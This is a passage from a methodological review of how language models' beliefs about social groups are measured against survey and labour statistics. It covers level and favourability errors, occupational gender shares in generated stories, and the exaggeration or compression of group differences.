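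Forcing each persona to choose one answer can change both the size and the order of group differences. Suppose 60% of librarians and 40% of surveyors agree with a statement, and a model estimates both shares correctly. If every persona gives its group's most likely answer, all the librarian personas agree and none of the surveyor personas do, so a difference of 20 points becomes 100. If the true shares are instead 80% and 60%, and the model's estimates are again correct, every persona agrees and the difference disappears.

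Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured how much the form of a model's answer affects its accuracy. Their score is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the real one. GPT-4's average score was .23 when it stated a distribution for a group, .28 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and .55 when the researchers used its next-word probabilities as the distribution. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have scored .36, so the same model did better or worse than an uninformed guess depending on the method. The probabilities were also unreliable in a simpler test, where the prompt stated how often a biased coin lands heads and the model had to reproduce that frequency.

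Those models are now old, but later comparisons also favour stated distributions for judging groups. Ahnert and colleagues tried eight methods on ten open models, generating about 32 million simulated answers to political questions. Stated distributions matched the answers of population subgroups well on all four surveys, but a forced choice was usually better at predicting a particular individual's answer. The two aims can conflict, as the title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) indicates. Predicting individuals well is therefore not a good reason to choose a prompt for studying stereotypes.

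Bang and colleagues compared direct estimates with personas in current models. They measured accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give the same mean squared error, so higher is better. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 23.2 with direct estimates and 22.0 with a panel of sixteen personas. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 20.3 and 16.0. The personas were no more accurate, though they took more work. But this test used national populations, so it does not show whether the two methods produce the same differences between groups within a country.

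da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, did compare two methods on the same groups, defined by traits such as country, age and education. They obtained answers to four survey questions from next-word probabilities and from full written replies, then divided the typical distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance in the survey. A ratio below 1 means compression and a ratio above 1 means exaggeration. Scores based on this ratio ranked 20 versions of the models quite similarly under the two methods for one question (a rank correlation of .91), but much less so for another (.50). da Silva and colleagues conclude that whether a model appears to compress or exaggerate depends partly on the method, and advise comparing models only within one method.

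### Refusals and trained caution

Developers train chatbots to be careful with claims about social groups, and each refusal to answer is a missing data point. If a model refuses more often for some groups or attributes than for others, the remaining answers are a biased sample of what it would have said. Wang and colleagues report refusals in a separate column, so readers can check for this problem.

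Other researchers write prompts that prevent refusals. In *Diverse, but Divisive*, Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rate the harm of false claims as a man or a woman would. One of their prompts mentioned the gender twice and had the model complete a sentence, and another listed the six permitted ratings. This approach leaves no ratings missing, but the wording that prevents refusals may also make the model emphasise gender.

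Caution can also affect answers without causing a refusal. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the characteristics listed by two chatbots were positive on average (.19 for ChatGPT and .26 for Mixtral, where zero is neutral), while those from a Llama 3 model without chatbot training were close to neutral (−.03). They suggest safety training as a possible reason, but the models also differ in their developers and training data. A better test would compare one model before and after chatbot training. Even then, positive descriptions can't establish valence inaccuracy without a criterion to compare them with.

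### Choosing a criterion

Official counts are the best criterion for facts such as the share of women in an occupation, because they cover nearly everyone. Attitudes have no official counts, so they require representative surveys. Meta-analyses usually express a group difference in standard deviations and give no figure for either group alone, so they can show whether a model exaggerates the difference but not whether it makes a level error.

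Neumann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 exaggerated gender differences, but their criterion was weak. They compared the model with 1,592 ratings from only 27 online workers, and men supplied about two-thirds of the ratings. Differences between so few men and women may reflect the individuals rather than their genders.

The criterion must also describe the right population at the right time. Bang and colleagues found that using another population's answer to the same question was about as accurate as asking 10 people from the right population, while using the right population's answer from an earlier poll, typically 12 days before, was as accurate as asking 286. The two figures come from different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, and opinions can change much more over several years than over 12 days.

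Self-reports are harder to interpret when people compare themselves with their own group. Suppose accountants are more careful than actors, but members of each profession rate their carefulness relative to their colleagues. Both groups might then average 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. A model that correctly judges accountants to be more careful would appear to exaggerate the difference, while personas that imitate the questionnaire answers would appear perfectly accurate. To avoid this, a researcher can ask the model how accountants rate themselves, or use a criterion based on behaviour.

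*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) raises a related concern, that models may reproduce national stereotypes instead of real differences. It predicts that models should then be more accurate where human stereotypes are more accurate, such as on gender differences in personality. But if self-reports are a poor criterion for national character, even a model with accurate beliefs would score lower on national differences than on gender differences, so this pattern would not settle whether models reproduce stereotypes.

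A model may also have seen the criterion during training. In tests by Bang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, but only as accurate as 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised General Social Survey results. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 49 respondents, and the sixteen models tested ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys.

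A memorised belief can still be accurate, just as a person who has read the census can have an accurate belief about occupations. Memorisation becomes a problem when researchers use the result to predict how accurate the model will be about groups or attributes without published figures.

### What measurement noise does

Even a good survey includes random error, and so may a model's answers. If this noise averages zero and is unrelated to the true values, it does not bias the average discrepancy, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the long run. It does lower the correlation:

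**Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the estimates × reliability of the criterion)**

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that is not noise. The formula holds because noise increases the standard deviations in the denominator of the correlation without changing how the true values vary together.

Suppose the differences between two groups have a variance of 250 across many attributes, as in the example of the four models. A survey of 100 people per group has a standard error of about 5 points for each share near 50%, so the noise in the difference has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50. The criterion's reliability is 250 / 300, or .83, and a model with perfect knowledge would get a correlation of only about .91. If the model's estimates were as noisy as the survey's, the correlation would fall to .83.

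Noise affects the other measures too. In the first case, the perfect model has a mean squared error of 50, nearly all of it in the order term. The noise also raises the criterion's standard deviation from 15.8 to 17.3, so the model seems to compress the differences slightly. Noise in the model's own estimates makes it seem to exaggerate them. Where sample sizes were available, Bang and colleagues subtracted the expected sampling noise from the squared error. Averaging the absolute discrepancies would not avoid the problem, because noise increases that average too.

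Most of the noise in direct estimates from strong models probably comes from the criterion. When Bang and colleagues asked four GPT and Claude models the same questions twice, the errors in the two runs correlated between .92 and .96, and averaging the runs improved accuracy by only 1% to 3%.

### Whether a model has a personal stereotype

Such stable errors make a model resemble a person with personal stereotypes, although models' errors are much more alike than people's. When the most accurate model in the study by Bang and colleagues missed a figure by more than 5 points, the second most accurate erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The best possible weighted average of all sixteen models was equivalent to 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. Averaging people's estimates helps much more, as it did in the study of 60 occupations.

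One explanation is that a model already averages over its many sources, so errors unique to individual writers have cancelled out and only widely shared ones remain. Another is that models learn the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. Agreement between models fits both explanations.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?*, found that personal and cultural stereotypes in four models covered largely the same topics. This suggests that a model does not have a separate set of opinions, but stereotypes about the same topic can still differ in their percentages. Researchers could test this more directly by asking a model for its own estimate of a figure and for the estimate an average person would give, then comparing both with the criterion. Until they do, it is safer to report a model's accuracy beside the human figures for both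 individuals and averages.

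## Errors of overall level and of favourability

A model can rank occupations correctly by their share of women and still overstate that share in nearly all of them, which is an error of overall level. It can also make an error of favourability, for example by crediting a group with too many good qualities and too few bad ones. Researchers have measured errors of level in models fairly well, but most work on favourability has no criterion, meaning a measure of the group's actual qualities to compare with the model's judgements.

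### Women in stories about work

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for the opening and setting of a story whose main character had a full name and a given occupation. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, each in a separate conversation. The request never mentioned gender, to avoid revealing that this was a test of bias. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers checked by hand. All three companies have since released stronger models.

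The criterion was the share of men in each occupation according to US labour statistics. Chen and colleagues also used ratings of human stereotypes from a 2003 study, in which people judged how likely a word such as "carpenter" was to refer to a man.

Every model overrepresented women, by an average of 14 to 29 percentage points across the occupations, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5.

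Chen and colleagues measured order with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of occupations that are in the same order in two lists minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau with the labour statistics averaged .56 across the ten models, so about 78% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average excess of women (points) | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with human ratings |
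|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | .66 | .74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18 | .34 | .46 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | .54 | .57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | .61 | .69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29 | .56 | .64 |

Chen and colleagues do not use the psychologists' terms, but their average excess is a level error, and their tau is a form of correlational accuracy based only on ranks. Models with smaller level errors do not consistently have higher tau. Gemini 1.5 Pro has one of the smaller level errors but by far the lowest tau, while Gemma 2 9B has nearly the largest level error but a higher tau than most.

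All ten models agreed more closely with the human ratings than with the labour statistics. Kotek and Dockum (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, reported the same pattern for sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect stereotypes more closely than they reflect the workforce. But the difference in tau is modest, at .03 to .12, and the labour statistics are coarser than the ratings. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one labour category. This coarseness could lower agreement with the labour statistics even if a model's judgements matched the actual workforce exactly.

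Writing a story is also different from making an estimate. A novelist who invents a female carpenter isn't claiming that most carpenters are women, and the same may be true of a model. Asking the models directly for the share of women in the same 106 occupations would show whether they also get the figures wrong. An excess of women in the stories doesn't mean that the models favour women, because a group's share of the workforce isn't a good or bad quality.

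### Why one overall share is not enough

We can learn little about a model's accuracy from the fact that 70% of its characters are women. The invented figures below show the share of women in three occupations of equal size, and the corresponding shares in stories by three models.

| Occupation | Actual | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyors | 20% | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Accountants | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
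| Librarians | 80% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Models X and Y have the same overall share of women. Model X's only error is adding 20 points to every occupation, but model Y also reverses the order of the occupations. Model Z has exactly the right overall share but reverses the order too. Counting the occupations with at least 80% women doesn't distinguish the models, because there is one in every column.

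Real errors of level are rarely as even as model X's, partly because a model cannot add 20 points to women's share of an occupation in which 90% of workers are already women. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore fitted an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 0% and 100%, to each model's shares, using more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. It then measured the shift at the median occupation, where about 36% of workers are women. GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium raised women's share by 10.7, 9.1 and 6.9 points, and Gemini 2.5 lowered it by 7.6.

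Even this measure can mislead. When van der Linden and colleagues pooled the four models, the shift was 6.1 points down, although three of the four shifted up. Gemini shifted down overall but greatly overrepresented women in some occupations, making 78% of engineers and 85% of software developers women, compared with 15% and 20% in the labour statistics. A single point on a fitted curve is a poor summary of a model that departs from the curve this much, so the discrepancies for individual occupations are worth reporting as well.

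Those discrepancies show that part of the excess of women is an error of order. All four models made most chefs women, when the true figure is 23%, but made truck drivers and electricians even more male than they are. *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) found a similar split in GPT-3.5. Its doctors, lawyers and research scientists were mostly women, while its carpenters and butchers were more male than human ratings suggest. A uniform shift would not affect prestigious and manual occupations so differently.

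### Simulated Americans and Koreans

*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* reports an August 2023 experiment that shows a level error in personality scores. GPT-4 played an adult from the United States or South Korea and filled in a ten-item questionnaire that scores each trait from 2 to 14. It did this 1,000 times for each combination of country and language, and the paper compares the average scores with published results from real people. The table shows the results for simulated Americans answering in English and simulated Koreans answering in Korean.

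| Trait | Americans, actual | Americans, simulated | Koreans, actual | Koreans, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8.88 | 10.04 | 8.47 | 9.60 |
| Agreeableness | 10.46 | 11.99 | 9.50 | 11.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 10.80 | 12.57 | 9.42 | 11.57 |
| Emotional stability | 9.66 | 10.10 | 8.36 | 9.56 |
| Openness | 10.76 | 11.43 | 8.46 | 10.71 |

GPT-4 got the direction of all five differences right, with Koreans scoring lower than Americans. But every simulated score was too high, by an average of 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. Because the Korean scores were too high by more, the average simulated difference between the countries was 0.69 points, compared with a real difference of 1.27. Measured in standard deviations, four of the five simulated differences were larger than the real ones, but only because the simulated people varied so little.

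Some of the apparent cultural difference came from the language of the questionnaire. When both simulated groups answered in English, the difference in conscientiousness fell from 1.00 point to 0.14. When both answered in Korean, the Koreans were slightly more agreeable than the Americans, which is the wrong direction.

The inflated scores also involve favourability. Each trait score combines two opposite items, such as one describing a dependable person and one describing a careless person for conscientiousness. Researchers reverse the scoring of the second item, so a habit of choosing high numbers for everything would cancel out. GPT-4 must have agreed too much with the first kind of item, too little with the second, or both. For most of the traits, this means it described its simulated people too favourably, even compared with how real people describe themselves.

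### Measuring valence inaccuracy in a model

Valence inaccuracy is a model's error about the gap between the rates of good and bad attributes. To compute it, a researcher needs attributes of both kinds whose real rates are known, and preferably two or more groups. In the invented figures below, volunteering counts as good and smoking as bad.

| | Volunteers | Smokes | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
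| Librarians, actual | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| Librarians, model's estimate | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Surveyors, actual | 25% | 15% | 10 |
| Surveyors, model's estimate | 28% | 18% | 10 |

The model's valence inaccuracy is +12 for librarians and zero for surveyors. The model overestimates both figures for surveyors by 3 points, but this level error cancels out when valence inaccuracy is calculated.

Most studies of favourability in models lack actual figures to check the model's estimates against. They compare groups by how positive the model's words about them are, or by how warm and competent it rates them. In this example, librarians would score 20 points higher than surveyors, and the study could not show that 8 of those points reflect a real difference. A model that scored both occupations at 14 would look impartial, but it would underrate librarians by 4 points and overrate surveyors by 4.

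Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models to rate how society views seven groups, including women, men, gay men and bisexual people, on traits of warmth and competence, using a scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings for each group fell between 2 and 4 for people and between 3 and 4 for the models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still placed the groups in much the same relative positions as people did, with women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. Gemini 1.5 Flash differed more.

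The models were therefore more favourable overall, but this does not mean they were less accurate. The question was about society's views, so a suitable criterion would be what a representative sample of people think of each group, but the 97 participants were guessing what other people think. Either the models overestimated society's goodwill or the participants underestimated it. The traits were also all positive, because models often refused to rate groups on negative ones, so a general tendency to give high ratings would look the same as a favourable view of the groups.

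In the same study, models' stories about bisexual, nonbinary and lesbian characters often focused on struggle and discrimination. Ostrow and Lopez object that such stories reduce a whole life to its painful experiences. That objection can be right whether or not the stories are accurate. To call them inaccurate, a researcher would need to know how common those experiences are.

Few studies compare a model's estimates of both favourable and unfavourable attributes with real figures. The closest is *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with a survey of 90,802 people. The models predicted how an average person in each country would rate statements about six values, such as care, loyalty and purity, on a scale of 1 to 5. They overestimated moral concern in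 Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in others such as Nigeria and Indonesia. Tests in local languages, with 4,666 more participants in nine countries, again showed underestimates for non-Western populations. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method and links the results to valence inaccuracy.

This is good evidence that the models' errors differ between countries, and it has the criterion that most work on favourability lacks. But all six attributes are values, with no bad attributes for comparison. If people in some countries choose higher numbers on any questionnaire, a model whose estimates did not reflect this habit would appear to underrate their morality. Not everyone would call all six values good, either. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier account of the project, reports that models especially overestimated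 care and underestimated purity. A reader who thinks purity has little to do with morality would not see underestimating it as unfavourable.

### What chatbot training changes

One explanation for these results is that safety training makes models mention women more and describe everyone more kindly, but does not change how the groups rank. The evidence is strongest for the change in level, but even that evidence is about chatbot training as a whole, and safety training is only part of it.

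Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training, and found that 82% of GPT-2 XL's main characters were men. But the two models also differ in size and training data.

Open models allow a better test, because their developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four versions of OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The first version had only learned to predict text. The other three came from successive later stages, which trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks with answers that a program can check. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high in these three versions as in the first. Multiplying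 the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women among an occupation's characters from 50% to 76%, or from 20% to 44%.

The rise after the first stage is large, but the first version also had a different prompt, written as a passage to continue. The three later versions shared a prompt, and the confidence intervals around their figures overlap heavily. Chatbot training cannot be the only cause, because the first version already gave nearly all of 84 candidate occupations a higher share of women than the labour statistics do. The example answers don't explain the rise in any simple way either, since they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associate the occupations with men.

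*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied an earlier generation of OLMo across 220 occupations. Compared with the real figures, the version without chatbot training wrote about too few women, the version trained on example answers came closer, and the version also trained on preferred answers wrote about too many. The last two versions were given the same prompt, so the comparison between them is more informative. The preferred answers were less dominated by male words than the rejected ones, so training may have rewarded the model for mentioning women.

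The ranking of occupations by women's share changed less than the overall level, but it did change. In Thaler and colleagues' study, chatbot training raised women's share most in fields such as science and engineering and least in manual work. Gadhia and colleagues report that occupational stereotypes persisted in OLMo 3, and male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. But their odds ratios can't be used to confirm that the whole ranking stayed the same, because the calculation assumes the same shift in every occupation.

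The evidence on favourability conflicts. The researchers who simulated Americans and Koreans suggest that training on human feedback may have inflated GPT-4's scores, but they call this speculative. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. In OLMo 3, however, chatbot training made stories about workers less positive and their portrayal of the workers less favourable. The prompt asked for the challenges each person faced, and the trained versions may simply have followed that instruction more closely.

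Stories about women lost less of their positive tone than stories about men when the prompt stated the worker's gender, but tended to lose more when the model chose the gender. Gadhia and colleagues had no criterion for how positive the stories should be, so these changes could have made the portrayals more or less accurate.

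## The size of differences between groups

A model can get the average across groups right and still exaggerate or understate the differences between them. This error can be measured by dividing the estimated difference by the real one. Suppose 60% of librarians and 40% of surveyors agree with a statement. A model that estimates 70% and 30% doubles the real difference, which gives a ratio of 2. A model that estimates 52% and 48% gives a ratio of 0.2. A negative ratio means that the model has the direction of the difference wrong.

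Compression can come from caution under uncertainty, but exaggeration needs another explanation. The best-developed one comes from research on people.

### Representativeness

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, build on an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An attribute is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. Representative attributes come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. The measure of representativeness is a likelihood ratio:

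**Representativeness = share of the group with the attribute ÷ share of the comparison group with it**

People think of Florida's residents as elderly. Only about 17% of them are, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, but Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of older people.

Predicting a believed percentage also requires a rule for how much extra weight the ratio adds. *Fairness in representation* (2019) raises the ratio to a power, and *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024) describes a similar rule that economists often use:

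**Believed share ∝ actual share × (likelihood ratio)^θ**

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. When θ (theta) is zero, beliefs are accurate. The invented example below uses a θ of ½, which multiplies each share by the square root of its ratio.

| Usual way to work | Librarians, actual | Surveyors, actual | Ratio for librarians | Librarians, believed | Surveyors, believed |
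|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 70% | 78% | 0.9 | 61% | 80% |
| Public transport | 20% | 20% | 1 | 18% | 19% |
| Bicycle | 10% | 2% | 5 | 21% | 1% |

For librarians who cycle, the result is 10 times the square root of 5, or 22.4, which is 21% of the 108.7 total for the three librarian results. The judge still correctly estimates that most librarians drive, but overestimates the difference in cycling between the occupations as 20 points instead of 8.

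Under this rule, the judge exaggerates only real differences. The judge's error also depends on the comparison group. If translators travel to work exactly as librarians do, every ratio between the two groups is 1 and the judge makes no error. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by showing participants a set of ordinary objects beside a comparison set. When they changed only the comparison set, participants' estimates of the first set shifted towards whatever had become representative of that set.

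If θ were negative, the judge would underestimate the difference between the two groups, and at θ = −½ the judge would believe they were identical. But the theory gives no reason for θ to be negative, so it cannot explain why people often make this error.

The theory is about human memory, and nobody has shown that models work the same way. Their training text could produce a similar effect if writers mention a group's distinctive traits more often than its common ones.

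### Where models place American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to six models. They took their criterion from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves on scales for political topics. On health insurance, for example, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. The survey also asks people where they would place the Democratic and Republican parties, which provides a human comparison. The researchers asked the models the party questions on ten topics, with 20 runs each.

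They measured exaggeration with γ (gamma):

**Believed Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)**

On health insurance, people who identify as Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats placed themselves at 3.1, a difference of 1.8. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9, which is 2 points too high. Dividing that error by the real difference of 1.8 gives a γ of about 1.1. People placed the party at 5.13, which gives a γ of about 0.1. If a judge makes the same error about Democrats in the other direction, the difference the judge believes in is 1 + 2γ times the real one.

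The table gives the average γ for these topics and for a second test, which used answers to a questionnaire about moral values.

| Judge | Political topics | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | .27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | .45 |
| GPT-4 | .89 | .60 |
| Llama 2 70B | .86 | .02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .90 |
| Llama 3 8B | .59 | −.33 |
| People | .44 | no data |

Every model exaggerated Republicans' political positions more than people did. Most models exaggerated Republicans' moral values less than their political positions, and Llama 3 8B did not exaggerate the moral values at all.

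The averages for politics understate the contrast between the models and people. On women's rights, Republicans and Democrats differed by only .27 points, so people's overestimate of about .9 points produced a γ of 3.3. That one topic accounts for most of the human average. The median γ across the ten topics is .12 for people, compared with .73 for GPT-4, 1.35 for GPT-3.5 and 1.48 for Gemini Pro.

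Measuring differences in scale points avoids dividing by such small numbers. On the nine topics with seven-point scales, the mean difference between Republicans and Democrats, calculated from the published averages, is 1.13 points. People estimated the difference at 1.52 points, Llama 2 70B at 2.15 and GPT-3.5 at 3.70.

Some of this apparent exaggeration may not be error. The question was about the parties, but the answers were compared with the views of ordinary people who identify with them, and a party's politicians and platform can be more extreme than its voters. The survey data also cover several decades, while the prompts gave no year. American partisans have moved apart on many issues, so a model that correctly described the parties of the 2020s would seem to exaggerate. The first problem also affects people's estimates, but the second does not, because respondents were judging the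 parties of their own time.

It is also unclear whether representativeness caused the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues calculated another coefficient, ε (epsilon), by dividing each model's error by a measure of how representative a party's most distinctive answers are. Most values were positive, which they interpret as a sign of representativeness. But γ and ε for Republicans are both calculated from the same error, so a model that exaggerates for any reason will usually get a positive ε.

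More specifically, the theory predicts greater exaggeration where a group's most representative answer is not its most common one. On a scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common and the most representative answer among Republicans. On defence spending, their most common answer was 4 and their most representative was 6. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans .89 points too high on the liberal-to-conservative scale and 2.01 points too high on defence spending. Three other models also had larger errors on defence spending. This fits the theory, but two topics are too few to confirm it.

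### Prompts meant to reduce exaggeration

People who realise that they are relying on representativeness can sometimes correct themselves, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three corrective prompts. In the first, they warned the model about representativeness. In the second, they asked it to give reasons. In the third, they showed it its first answer with the warning and asked it to revise the answer.

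κ (kappa) measures the effect using the answer that was most distinctive of Republicans in the model's output. It is the ratio of that answer's frequency for Republicans to its frequency for Democrats, divided by the real share of Republicans who gave that answer. GPT-4's average κ on the political topics fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt.

κ also depends on the number of runs, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. If a model always places Republicans at 6 and never places Democrats there, the ratio is infinite. To avoid this, the researchers added one to the count for every option. The ratio is then 21 to 1 after 20 runs, but only 6 to 1 after five.

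About 37% of Republicans chose 6 on the liberal–conservative scale. Dividing by .37 gives a κ of about 57 for 20 runs and 16 for five. The published values for GPT-4 are 56.65 without a corrective prompt and 16.18 with the warning. Several other values fall by almost exactly the same factor of 3.5. This suggests that the researchers ran the corrective prompts fewer times, in which case κ could have fallen even if the answers stayed the same.

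κ can also rank models the wrong way round. On the same scale, Llama 2 70B always placed Republicans at 5, close to their real average of 5.11, while GPT-4 placed them at about 6. Yet Llama 2 had the higher κ, at 84, because fewer Republicans chose 5. Comparing the distance between the parties before and after each corrective prompt would show more directly whether the prompts work.

### Two studies with opposite results

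Two studies from 2026 tested exaggeration and compression with simulated survey respondents, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answer survey questions as particular people. For ten questions from the General Social Survey, the prompts gave a real American's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. For 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the prompts gave age, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area, but no political information. About 100 simulated people answered each question. The real figures came from the full surveys, which had 14,704 and 91,774 respondents respectively.

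For each question and trait, the researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of answers at the high end of the scale. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the real one for the American questions and 2.5 times for the world questions. Across the four models, the median ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times the real gap for the American questions and from 2.0 to 4.7 times for the world questions. On a world question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points in the real answers and 74 in Sonnet 4.6's.

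Chen and colleagues also calculated the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, and political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers. In the models' answers, political views explained up to 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

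In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans about economic inequality, with 63 questions and 1,000 people, and a 2023 survey of Americans about national identity, with 27 questions and 1,513 people. Each prompt gave eight of a real respondent's answers to other questions and 15 facts about the person, such as income, education and religion, but not party or ideology. Eleven open models produced a probability for every answer option, and three commercial models did the same for the Pew questions.

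The researchers averaged these probabilities within each group and compared every pair of groups. They kept pairs whose real difference was at least 5 points and statistically distinguishable from zero, which left 1,281 comparisons in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the other. In both surveys, the median model's differences were .21 times the size of the real ones.

A statistical model given the same information recovered .74 of the real differences in the Pew survey and .55 in the other. The researchers gave it an advantage by training it on other respondents' answers to the same questions, but its results show that the prompts contained enough information to predict much larger differences between groups.

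The individual models varied a great deal. The table shows the median ratio for eight of the fourteen.

| Model | Pew survey | National identity survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | .85 | .64 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | .64 | .49 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | .64 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | .53 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .33 | .32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .27 | .06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .21 | .36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .01 | .05 |

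A low median ratio can come from differences in the wrong direction as well as differences that are too small. If a model's differences were all the right size but half pointed the wrong way, the positive and negative ratios would balance and the median would be near zero. But much of the error here does come from differences that are too small. For three in ten real differences, the median model's answers put the groups less than 5 points apart. For example, the share who thought the federal government should not prioritise reducing economic inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White respondents, but seven of the eleven open models showed a gap of no more than 5 points.

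### Whether the models or the prompts explain the conflict

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which exaggerated group differences in one study and compressed them in the other. Differences between the models therefore cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

Within each study, however, larger models usually produced larger differences. In *Necessary for What?*, the larger model had a higher ratio in all five model families tested at two sizes. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political and other traits usually explained more of the variation for Sonnet than for Haiku, and for the larger Llama than for the smaller one. This tendency made models more accurate in the first study and less accurate in the second. A stronger model may use the traits in its prompt more, whether or not they matter for the question.

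The most obvious difference between the prompts in *When Synthetic Users Fail* is that only the American ones named political views and party. The prompts in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also named party and ideology, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in real ones. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was also too large. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three models tested, so newer systems can still exaggerate party differences. But that model answered all the questions for a persona at once, which may have made its answers more consistently partisan.

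Politics also stands out from other traits in the same prompts. For the American questions, the median excess in the share of variance explained was between 3 and 10 percentage points across all the traits that Chen and colleagues examined, but at least 50 for political views and gender roles. This is good evidence that models exaggerate political differences more than most others. Wang and colleagues did not compare parties, so their results do not contradict it.

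The models exaggerated many differences even though the World Values Survey prompts did not mention politics, so naming politics is not necessary for exaggeration. No one has shown that adding a party label causes a model to exaggerate differences between, say, racial or income groups. Testing that would require asking the same questions with and without the label.

The earlier answers that Wang and colleagues included in their prompts probably did not make the models pay less attention to group labels. Seven models reproduced about as many group differences without those answers as with them. The models also followed the labels closely when the researchers gave each respondent someone else's profile. In the median model, predicted ownership of stocks or mutual funds then differed by 51 points between respondents labelled as having a high income and those labelled as having a lower one, but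 by only 2 points between respondents who really had those incomes.

### Attitudes, circumstances and the form of the answer

Language models seem to reproduce group differences in circumstances better than those in attitudes. Wang and colleagues divided the Pew questions into circumstances, such as savings and debts, and attitudes, such as views on the causes of inequality. They counted a difference as reproduced if a model's answers showed a clear difference of at least 5 points in the right direction. The median language model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, so the difficulty of predicting attitudes does not fully explain the language models' weaker result.

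The contrast between circumstances and attitudes also held for large differences. Among differences of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92% in circumstances and 34% in attitudes. The researchers chose the division after an initial look at some of the data, so it should be tested on another survey.

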